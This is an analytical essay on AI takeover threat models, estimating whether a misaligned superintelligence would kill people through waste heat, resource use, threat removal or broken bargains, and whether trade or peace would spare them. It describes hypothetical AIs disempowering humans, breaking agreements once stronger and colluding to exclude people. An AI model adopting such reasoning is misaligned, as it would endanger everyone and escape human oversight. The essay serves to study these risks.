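An AI could kill people without wanting anything from them. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion. Heat is the by-product of that expansion that is easiest to estimate from physics.

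Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it gets hotter. Energy from fuel or nuclear reactors adds heat to what the Sun already supplies. Cleaner power stations and more efficient chips do not remove this limit, although efficient chips do more work for the same heat.

The amount of heat that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the temperature rises only with the fourth root of the heat. In the simple model that Balbi and Lingam use, this gives

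T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

Here T is the average surface temperature in kelvins and Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The 288 is today's average temperature, about 15°C. The 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, in watts per square metre. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre, the planet reflects 30 per cent of it, and the rest is averaged over the Earth's whole surface, which has four times the area of the disc that intercepts the light.

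Q is now about 0.04, which warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases trap almost 70 times as much heat. Nine doublings would raise Q to about 20, and the formula then gives a temperature of 294 kelvins, which is six degrees of warming.

World energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1800. At that rate it doubles every 35 years, so nine doublings would take about three centuries. An economy without human workers might grow much faster. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated its maximum growth rate from official tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He assumed that robots do all the work and that the economy reinvests everything it makes in more machines, power stations and factories. Under those assumptions, output would double about once a year, even with 2017 production methods and no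 new inventions. Growth would start more slowly, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two.

We can combine Binder's timetable with the formula, though he does not discuss waste heat himself. In the last column below, we assume that energy use first follows his electricity figures and then doubles every year.

| Warming | Likely consequence | Energy use compared with 2022 | Doublings | Years at 2 per cent growth | Years on Binder's timetable |
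|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 500 times | 9 | 315 | 13 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals | 1,000 times | 10 | 350 | 14 |
| 42°C | The planet may begin to lose its water to space | 4,300 times | 12 | 420 | 16 |
| 85°C | Average surface temperature reaches boiling point | 11,000 times | 13.4 | 470 | 17 |

Balbi and Lingam took the first three thresholds from earlier research. Nachtrieb and Smith used the last one in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, where they calculated that growth in energy use of 15 per cent a year would bring the Earth's surface to boiling point in 67 years. AI's use of electricity has recently grown at about that rate. But AI accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and the 67-year figure is for a world in which all energy use grows that fast from now on.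 *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it boiled.

The temperatures in the table are probably too low. The formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would add to the warming, and when Balbi and Lingam tried it on a case that climate models had covered, it gave 0.36 degrees where the models gave 0.44 to 0.54. However, errors of this size hardly affect the timing. If it took only half as much heat as the formula implies to reach each threshold, the planet would get there one doubling sooner, which is one year on Binder's timetable.

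His timetable is less certain. It assumes AI that can do any job a person can, which does not exist yet. He also thinks output would take closer to two years to double if the economy avoided fossil fuels, which would put the first threshold about 20 years away instead of 13. No known economy has grown nearly this fast.

If the AI ran on solar power instead, it would add much less heat, because panels mostly collect light that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Balbi and Lingam estimate this extra heat at no more than 30 per cent of the power collected. But if half the sunlight reaches the ground and panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, they would cover all the land on Earth, including every field and town, once energy use had doubled about eight times from today's level. People would lose their food supply at about the level of energy use where heat from the other route would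 become dangerous.

The more famous danger, in which an AI surrounds the Sun with collectors and leaves the Earth in the dark, would require much more growth. Using the Sun's whole output would take about 44 doublings of today's energy use. In a comment on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, wrote that he thought rapid industrialisation wrecking the climate was both more important and more plausible than a shell of collectors blocking out the Sun.

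In these scenarios, people are more likely to die from habitat loss than from having their bodies harvested. Harvesting would take deliberate effort and yield only as much energy as a few seconds of sunlight. An AI could destroy the habitat just by building on the Earth for long enough without caring what happened to the people there. Machines can work in air that would kill a person, so the AI could keep building after the Earth became uninhabitable for people.

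### The price of restraint

An AI could spare people and still run industry on the Earth. By the same formula, it could use about 80 times as much energy as the world does today and warm the planet by only one degree. It could also cancel out the first six degrees of warming from waste heat by putting shades in space to block about 9 per cent of the sunlight. After that, it would have to grow elsewhere.

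If the AI went on to surround the Sun with collectors, it would need to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres. Dividing the area of the Earth's disc by the area of a sphere whose radius is that distance gives the share of the Sun's output that the AI would forgo, about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

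Keeping people alive without preserving the Earth would take far fewer resources. The bodies of 8 billion people, at 100 watts each, use 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Growing food and maintaining a habitat would take many times more energy, but even at 10 kilowatts per person, about four times the present world average, the total would be only two parts in ten trillion.

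Greenblatt ranks the options in the same order. He thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources, keeping people alive in their bodies would take less than that, and keeping them only as uploads might take a trillionth or less. An AI with only a very weak preference for human survival might therefore choose an option that takes fewer resources than preserving the Earth. For example, it might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter, though they would have lost nearly everything else.

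Soares suggested that sparing people could also put an AI at risk, because people who had built one superintelligence might build a second that could threaten the first. He thought killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano replied that a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent guards to each person. Ten guards per person, each using a kilowatt, would take another two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output. Guarding people might take up much more of an AI's resources early on, when it controlled less and people could still do it serious harm.

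All these losses are even smaller for an AI with goals beyond the solar system, because the Sun is only one of an enormous number of stars. Sparing people would mainly delay such an AI.

Because space is expanding, a probe that sets out too late will never reach some distant galaxies. On standard estimates, a probe that left now at close to the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies currently within about 16 billion light years. Each year of delay shrinks this distance by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the AI would lose about 3 parts in 16 billion of the reachable universe for each year it waited, or about 16 parts in a trillion for each month.

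Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano also guessed that the delay from keeping the Earth livable would be closer to a month than a year. He estimated that killing people would give an AI between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion more resources. The arithmetic about galaxies fits both estimates if they are right that the delay would be about a month or less.

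Neither of them derives the one-month figure, though. The delay depends on how soon industry in space could grow without supplies from the Earth, and on how much faster the AI could start that industry if it were willing to ruin the planet. But the guess doesn't have to be accurate for the conclusion to hold. If the delay were 100 months, a little over eight years, an AI that simply wanted as many galaxies as possible would still lose less than two parts in a billion.

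### Is nearly free cheap enough?

On one reading of these numbers, sparing people would take so small a share of an AI's resources that it would need hardly any reason to do it. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would gladly spend more than that on things like treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. When so few resources are involved, he argued, even a tiny preference about people would matter more than the resources. A tiny preference for people to be dead would therefore also be enough to decide the matter.

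Yudkowsky reads the numbers differently. He was answering people who say that superintelligent AI will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time. The Earth's share of the Sun's output, applied to that fortune, comes to $77.18. If you wrote to Arnault and asked for $77.18, he would not send it, although he would never notice the difference. (He might pay for something he wanted, but whether people would have anything to sell to a superintelligence is a separate question.)

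Yudkowsky accepts the objection that rich people give money away all the time, and says that Arnault could certainly spend $77 on a particular cookie "if he wanted to". Whether he buys it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune. Handing out $77 at random would not make him likely to buy it either, because he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend it on. If an AI did want people to live, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because it could keep everyone alive on a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

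Both readings can be true, because Christiano's figures concern how strong a motive an AI would need, while Yudkowsky's analogy is about an AI that has no motive at all. If Arnault cared enough about your request to spend up to a billionth of his fortune on it, or $170, you would get your $77.18. If he cared a thousand times less, his limit would be 17 cents. An AI that cared that little would not give up the Earth's sunlight, but it would give up enough energy to run shelters for everyone at 10 kilowatts each, which comes to less than 4 cents on the same scale. If Arnault didn't care at all, he wouldn't pay even a hundredth of a cent.

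Soares and Christiano disagreed less about this than their long exchange suggests. Soares said that his essay dealt only with an AI that is truly indifferent to people, and that the case for expecting everyone to die also needs the claim that AI will be like that. Christiano thought that this second claim was the crux and that Soares had hardly argued for it. Calculations about sunlight can't settle whether a misaligned AI would care even slightly about people, because that depends on how training shapes its goals.

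A slight motive to spare people might also not be enough to save them, because the estimate that sparing them would take few resources assumes that the AI can wait. Suppose two AIs are competing and each doubles its industry every year. If one pauses for a month to spare people, its rival ends up about 6 per cent larger. If both pause for that month, together they lose only 16 parts in a trillion of the reachable universe, so they would do better to agree to pause, if each could trust the other to keep the agreement. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

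An impatient AI would have a similar problem even without a rival. If it valued everything 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by nearly a thousandth, millions of times more than the loss in galaxies. But Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less interested in a slow takeover and more willing to accept a deal from people.

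Greenblatt also considers an AI that would slightly prefer people to live but never acts on that preference. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take little effort. An AI rebuilding the solar system might be better at it, since it would already be managing a vast number of small tasks. Greenblatt thinks this kind of neglect is plausible but unlikely.

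## Would trade or peace pay an AI better than taking?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still leave them alone if they had something to sell, or if fighting them would use up more than it won. Economists have a reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners, and political scientists have a similar reason to expect peace between rivals. Both arguments use simple arithmetic, so we can check what they assume and whether those assumptions would hold for a superintelligence.

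### Hotdogs and buns

*Comparative advantage* is the result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Some people conclude from it that a superintelligence would rather trade with humanity than rob it. Yudkowsky disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, though he starts with an example in which both parties do gain from trade.

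Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonians take 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvanians take 10 hours to make either batch. Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs.

| | Hours without trade | Hotdogs made with trade | Buns made with trade | Hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 | 15 | 60 | 25 |
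| Sylvania | 50 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

After the swap, each country has its 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and both have worked less. This is possible because a Freedonian could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hotdog, while a Sylvanian could make only 1.5. Both countries benefit from any price between those two figures, such as the 2 buns per hotdog in Yudkowsky's example.

The law doesn't imply that the gain will be large. If Freedonians became a million times faster at everything and wanted a million times as much food, the same swap would save them one part in 26 million of their working time.

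The law also assumes that the Sylvanians will survive and keep their country. The table includes hours of work but not the food the workers eat or the land they live on. If Freedonia's army could easily seize Sylvania, Freedonians would want to compare the hour they save by trading with what they could grow on Sylvanian land. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who reached the Americas could not count on getting more from the inhabitants' labour than from their land.

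### What a person would have to earn

An AI that could take what people live on, and cared only about its own goals, would find a person worth keeping only if

value of the person's output > upkeep cost

Upkeep cost is the resources needed to keep the person alive, valued at what those resources would yield in their best other use. The person's output is worth no more to the AI than what the AI would have to give up to get the same thing elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's example, you can sell Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77 only if he values it at more than $77 and can't buy it for less from anyone else.

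Consider a technician who repairs 20 cables a day for an AI. Her food, housing and air take 10 kilowatts, or 240 kilowatt-hours a day. The AI has robots, but they are clumsy, and each repair they make takes 30 kilowatt-hours once we include the energy to build and maintain them. Her work therefore saves the AI 600 kilowatt-hours a day, which is well above her upkeep. A few years later, better robots need only 5 kilowatt-hours per repair. She works as well as ever, but her output is now worth 100 kilowatt-hours a day, and keeping her leaves the AI 140 worse off. (All these figures are invented, apart from the 10 kilowatts, which is the allowance for food and habitat used earlier.)

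Comparative advantage still holds in the second case. If the technician owned solar panels that the AI couldn't touch, she could offer to do repairs for 4 kilowatt-hours each. The AI would save 20 kilowatt-hours a day, and she would earn 80. But if the AI could simply take the panels, it would gain 240 kilowatt-hours a day and lose only the saving of 20. The law shows how to make good use of people who are there anyway and whose property is safe, and it is silent on whether a stronger party should leave them there. (Where the law still protected property, people might live on rent even if their wages fell below subsistence, but that depends on how competition with AI affected wages and land.)

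### Horses, cows and ants

Horses are the usual example of workers whose work became worth less than their upkeep. Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that their numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, although they could pull as much as before. He adds that the horses that are no longer economically useful are still here because some people enjoy having them around.

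This could happen to people less easily than the comparison with horses implies. People own land, make laws and can fight back, whereas horses never owned the fields that grew their hay, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. An AI would therefore need a great deal of power before it could treat people as farmers treated horses.

People also often argue that AI won't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks this underestimates ants, which could do plenty of work that people would pay for. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. She allows $5 in case it takes more than that to get the ants to give up foraging. Meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or 70 grams a day, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops less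 than 50 grams of crumbs a day. A colony could therefore clear the crumbs for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

On these rough guesses, ants' work would easily be worth more than their upkeep. We don't employ them because we can't tell them what to do or that we will feed them for it, and they may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. An AI, by contrast, could talk to us. Grace also points out that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it.

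But horses are an awkward case for this reassuring argument. People could communicate with horses well enough to plough a field, and horses still lost their jobs. Communication makes trade possible, but it doesn't make anybody's output worth more than their upkeep. Grace accepts most of this. She writes that AI systems will probably do everything people do at some point, and that we will then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She is still hopeful because AI might become very powerful while people still have many niche uses.

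Soares thinks being useful would not protect people for long. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to take a person apart once it can rearrange the atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that doesn't ask for payment. He thinks cows have survived partly because nobody yet knows how to turn their parts into something more useful than a cow. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, where he says people can't turn grass into meat as cows do because they can't yet match what natural selection produced. He expects superintelligences to do better than natural selection.

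The part about atoms is weak, because a person's atoms are easy to find elsewhere. The AI could build its better partner out of rock and keep the person as well. It has to choose only if both need something scarce, such as land or sunlight, and the choice then depends again on whether the person's output exceeds their upkeep. In the long run it probably would not, if the AI can build machines that do every human job with fewer resources. This is a judgement about future technology, but it follows almost directly from the definition of a superintelligence. The exception would be something only humans can supply, such as evidence about humans.

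### Why rivals usually make a deal

People might also survive because taking what they have would mean a war. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model from political science to this question. Two sides are in dispute over a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner gets the whole pot, except for a share d that the war destroys. If the AI wins with probability p, each side can expect the following from a war:

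AI: p(1 − d)

People: (1 − p)(1 − d)

If the disputed resources are worth 1 in total and war destroys a share d of them, the two sides' expected payoffs from fighting add up to 1 − d, so peace leaves an extra d to share out. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 per cent of the resources, each can expect 0.4 from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 and humans the rest.

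Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, gives several reasons to expect war between people and AI. One is that the two sides might disagree about who would win. Suppose fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources in dispute. If the AI put its own chances at 70 per cent and people put them at only 30 per cent, each side would expect war to bring it 56 per cent of the original resources, and no division could give both that much. A deal becomes impossible once the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds people's estimate by more than 25 percentage points.

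Goldstein expects humans and AIs to differ widely in their estimates of who would win a war, because scores on a multiple-choice test don't translate into odds of winning and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. People might also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain with them.

A deal can also fail because one side can't be trusted to keep it, which is likely when that side is growing stronger. Suppose people and an AI will share a pot worth 1 every year for ten years. The AI would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and 90 per cent from next year on. A war destroys a fifth of everything, and the winner gets all that is left in the remaining years.

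If people fight now, they can expect 5.6. If they wait, the AI could expect 6.48 from a war over the last nine years and will insist on at least that much. Even with all of this year's pot, people would then get at most 3.52, so they do better to attack now. Yet both sides would prefer a lasting split of 6 for people and 4 for the AI, since the AI can expect only 2.4 from a war this year. But in a year's time the AI would gain by breaking that agreement. It might also see the attack coming and strike first.

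Goldstein thinks AI capabilities could grow in sudden jumps, which would make this problem worse than a slow shift in power would. Some of the most obvious things to bargain over would also shift power. Agreeing to an off switch would weaken the AI, and being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it.

If a war did start, it might be hard to limit. Human armies often restrain themselves at boundaries that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, while its opponent gets 0.3. So holding back is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. An AI may have no civilians or cities for people to spare in return, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

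His remedies include limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, giving AI systems a territory (he suggests Antarctica), and giving them property and contract rights so that they can trade with people. Trading partners have more to lose from a war, but this reason for peace would weaken as people's work became less valuable to the AI.

### If one side is vastly stronger

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks such models don't apply to a dramatically stronger AI, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the weaker side can do so little harm.

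Under the formula, if the AI had a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and war destroyed only 0.1 per cent of the pot, a deal would still be possible, but people would get only between about 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. If the pot were the Sun's whole output, that share would be far more than they needed, since the Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of it. War would be better for the AI than leaving the Earth its sunlight only if the AI's chance of losing and the share destroyed added up to less than 4.5 parts in ten billion.

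This may be a strong argument for peace when an AI has only just become stronger than humanity, but it requires people to remain able to threaten the AI, however slightly, for as long as they want the sunlight. An AI that kept growing could reach a point where a surprise attack carried almost no risk, and under the model it would then have no reason to honour the agreement. One way round this is Bostrom's idea that an AI could give itself the goal of keeping its promises and let others verify that it has that goal.

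There might also be several powerful AI systems, which would have reasons to avoid war with each other. One commenter on Soares's essay suggested that they could agree to divide the gains from dismantling the biosphere and leave people out of the negotiations. Another doubted that AI systems would find it easier to coordinate with one another than with people. The first view has some historical support, since European powers fought one another constantly while they colonised other continents.

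### People as a threat

A small chance of losing makes a deal attractive to an AI, but it could also be a reason to kill people, since they might build the rival superintelligence that Soares warned of. Christiano replied that guarding against this would take very little, which seems right for a powerful AI. It might not need to watch anybody closely. People can't build a superintelligence without advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so the AI could take away the chip factories and large data centres and leave everything else.

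But guards would not eliminate the risk. Christiano put the remaining chance of serious trouble from humanity at much less than one in a billion. Suppose the chance were exactly one in a billion, and the AI would lose a hundredth of everything it had if the trouble came. The expected loss would then be one part in a hundred billion, about 50 times what it would take to run ten one-kilowatt guards for every person. An AI with no concern for people could still come out slightly ahead by killing them, if trying to kill them were less risky than guarding them. The threat is therefore still a reason to kill people, but a very weak one that even slight care for them would probably outweigh.

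An AI has more reason to kill people while it is weak. Christiano thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, or that it might carry out threats to make people back down. But a weak AI is also likely to depend on people to run its power stations and chip factories, so killing them would shut it down too. The most dangerous period would come after the AI stopped needing people but before it could easily contain them.

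### While AI still needs human hands

A listener to the podcast objected that an AI would depend on people, asking Yudkowsky how it could use anyone's atoms without somebody to act for it in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that an AI on the internet could most easily start by getting people to do things for it, and that plenty would be happy to help. He said it would not rely on them for long, because people are "glacially slow" compared with a mind thinking thousands of times faster. It would have them build the first tiny factories without telling them what the factories were for, and after that it would no longer need people.

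How long this would take is a matter of judgement. Yudkowsky's answer relies on the AI inventing machinery that does not exist. One commenter on Soares's essay thought shortages of capital, materials, energy and robots would make this nearly impossible within days, however clever the AI was. Another expected a superintelligent AI to take closer to one year than ten, and possibly only a month, to develop advanced technology such as nanotechnology.

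During the transition, people would easily pass the upkeep test. They would also have a lot of bargaining power as a group, because they could refuse to work, but a single worker would have very little and might not even know who the employer was. Any promise the AI made in return for their help would also face the problem of the growing rival, because the AI would have to keep it at a time when it no longer needed them.

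AI systems have already begun to hire people for physical work, on a small scale. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) search for workers and pay them. Early jobs offered on the site included holding up a sign in a crowded place for $100 and collecting a parcel from a post office, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. The article described the site as probably a gimmick, but one that pointed to a real limit of language models.

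Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, counted 303 listings on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. The median pay was $25. Of the listings, 99 were posted through software channels, but people can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI decided to post them. Only 37 listings were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker places filled.

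By 31 May, the number of listings had grown, but most of the requesters still seemed to be human. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks, all but one of them from RentAHuman. About half required physical action, and requesters had already cancelled 404. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, and these came from 20 names. Nobody had verified the labels, and they could be wrong in either direction. In February, every listing that arrived through a software channel had been labelled "human".

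In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a journalist describes working on the site for two days and earning nothing. Wilkins's *Boss Moves* appears to describe the same trial. The AI employer sent the journalist a stream of messages, and his last job, putting up Valentine's Day flyers, turned out to be advertising for an AI company. So far, the site provides stronger evidence that people are willing to work for AI than that AI has much work to offer.

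Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is a clearer case. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it muddled their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), a reporter saw the staff greeting customers and restocking shelves.

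Fortune (2026) reported that two full-time workers were legally employed by Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, which guarantees their pay. An AI agent also recruited a barista for the company's café, from the job advert to the offer. These cases show that current AI can find people and direct their work, with some blunders. They don't show an AI hiring people for its own purposes, because the company chose the goal and can end the experiment.

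Some people are now paid to help shorten this kind of dependence. Robots can't learn how hands move from text on the internet, so robotics companies are buying videos of people washing dishes and doing other chores (Komando, 2026, *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*). An app better known for matching line cooks with restaurants recruits people to wear the cameras. If the training works, robots will need fewer resources to do each task, and the same work done by hand will be worth less.

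## Would human brains be useful to an AI as computing hardware?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. If brains can do more computing per joule than chips, an AI might want to keep people as computing hardware, even if robots come to need fewer resources than people for physical work.

### Bodies as batteries

Most people know a cruder version of this idea from *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines keep people in pods and draw power from their bodies. Syfy rejects the film's premise because energy cannot be created (the first law of thermodynamics), and all the energy a body gives off comes from food. The Spanish science magazine Mètode calls the saga "based on magic" for the same reason.

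The machines would lose most of the energy in the food. A person takes in about 100 watts as food and gives off about 100 watts as heat, but little of that heat can be turned into electricity because the body is only slightly warmer than its surroundings. An engine running between a body at 37°C and a room at 20°C can convert at most 5.5 per cent of it, or 5.5 watts per person. If the machines burned the food in a power station that was 40 per cent efficient, they would get 40 watts and wouldn't need the pods.

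The film's machines also feed the dead to the living. One body has enough food energy to feed a person for about 52 days, so feeding someone who lived to 70 would take about 490 bodies.

*Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?* repeats a persistent rumour that the writers of *The Matrix* first planned to have the machines use people as processors, but an executive found this too complex for audiences. Using brains as processors would not break any law of physics. Whether it would be worthwhile depends on how much computing a brain does.

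### How much does a brain compute?

Researchers usually measure the brain's computing power in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers) per second. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* His main method starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, which each carry an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying these figures gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

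Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10 per cent. He stresses that the science is far from settled. Even for the retina, one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system, an early estimate was 10⁹ operations a second, while recent neural-network models imply 10¹³ or 10¹⁴.

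Counting parts can also give a figure that is much too high. If somebody who didn't understand computers counted one operation for every transistor in Nvidia's V100 chip at every tick of its clock, they would get 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴.

Later work hasn't narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 10¹⁶, give or take a factor of ten. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) proposes 6.24 × 10¹⁸, based on its own model of how neurons group into spheres. That model also implies that the brain reaches 79 per cent of the efficiency physics allows, whereas Sharma puts it about a million times below that limit. Ma and Guo's figure is best treated as an outlier.

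Sharma uses a figure of 10¹² operations per joule for chips, which allows for the energy that real AI workloads spend on moving data, cooling and idle time. The table shows how much power chips would need to match one brain at that efficiency and at 200 times that efficiency.

| Operations per second | Basis | Power with today's chips | Power with chips 200 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Bottom of Carlsmith's main range | 10 watts | 0.05 watts |
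| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 1 kilowatt | 5 watts |
| 10¹⁶ | Sharma's central figure | 10 kilowatts | 50 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's main range | 100 kilowatts | 500 watts |
| 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | Ma and Guo | 6,240 kilowatts | 31 kilowatts |

At the bottom of the range, chips already use half as much power as a brain. The brain is 50 times as efficient as chips at 10¹⁵ and 5,000 times as efficient at 10¹⁷.

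But an AI that kept people would have to supply each of them with more than the 20 watts a brain uses. With the allowance of 10 kilowatts for a person's food and habitat, chips use much less power than people if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the same amount if it performs 10¹⁶. At 10¹⁷, people use a tenth as much power as chips. If chips became 200 times as efficient, people would still use less power only on Ma and Guo's estimate.

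### Joules per word

We can compare people and AI systems by the energy they use for the same work, instead of by counting operations. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) does this for language. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. The 12 language models in the study, running on Nvidia chips, used clearly less per word.

Olin-Ammentorp counts all of the brain's power use as the power needed for speech, even though the brain also handles vision, hearing and regulation of the body. Olin-Ammentorp argues that these activities are not optional, so an AI using a person to produce text would have to power them as well.

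He also explains where brains still do better. A brain is efficient while doing one thing for one person, whereas a chip uses so much energy fetching the model from memory that it becomes efficient only by serving many users at once. He estimates that a brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest of the 170 AI chips he surveyed holds 0.288 terabytes.

People also use much less energy to learn than the largest AI models do. Living for 25 years at 100 watts takes about 22 megawatt-hours, which he equates to training a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Training the largest models takes a thousand megawatt-hours or more, enough to sustain at least 46 people for 25 years. However, an AI could train a model once and make a million copies, but it would have to raise each person separately.

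### How much better could chips get?

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvins, a little above room temperature, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

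At 10¹² operations per joule, a chip uses 350 million times this minimum for each operation. An operation erases more than one bit, but even if it erased 1,000, chips could in principle become 350,000 times as efficient. Landauer's limit applies to brains too. At body temperature, a brain's 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, which is one reason Carlsmith doubts that matching a brain would take more than 10²¹ operations a second.

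Current chip technology will probably stop improving long before it reaches Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, point out that much of the energy goes into charging wires. Fetching one bit from memory takes about 30 times as much energy as an operation on 16-bit numbers. They estimate a 50 per cent chance that efficiency will stop improving after a roughly 200-fold gain over Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, though that figure could easily be off by a factor of five. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

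A superintelligence might not be limited to today's kinds of chips. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing, in which the inputs of every step can be recovered from its outputs, so the computer never has to erase anything. This is the only known way to avoid Landauer's limit, and it has no known fundamental minimum energy requirement. It would require very different circuits, which Ho and colleagues left out of their estimate.

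An AI also may not be short of energy. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. A chip that needed no electricity would have cut the combined cost by only 9 per cent. An efficient brain would be most valuable to an AI that had plenty of hardware but couldn't get enough power.

### What the comparison leaves out

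An AI could not use most of what happens in a brain, so a count of operations per joule overstates how useful a brain would be as hardware. Engineers can load a new program onto a chip in seconds, but not onto a brain. Each brain is also wired differently, so an interface that worked for one person might not work for the next.

An AI could give people tasks through their eyes and ears, as employers do now. But Olin-Ammentorp cites research suggesting that people handle only about ten bits of information a second, whether they are talking, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. To use the rest of the brain's capacity, the AI would need to connect to the neurons directly and somehow get them to work on its problem.

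Evolution shaped those neurons to keep an animal alive, so they may be badly suited to designing factories or searching for prime numbers. Suppose a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second but only 1 per cent of them contribute to the AI's task. The brain's 50-fold advantage over chips then becomes a twofold disadvantage, before counting the rest of the body.

Brains are also slow. The H100's clock ticks almost two million times as often as the fastest neurons fire. A brain makes up for this by doing many things at once, but that doesn't help with calculations where each step depends on the one before. People also need sleep and medical care, take about two decades to grow up, and lose most of what they have learned when they die. An AI can repair a computer or move the software on it to another one.

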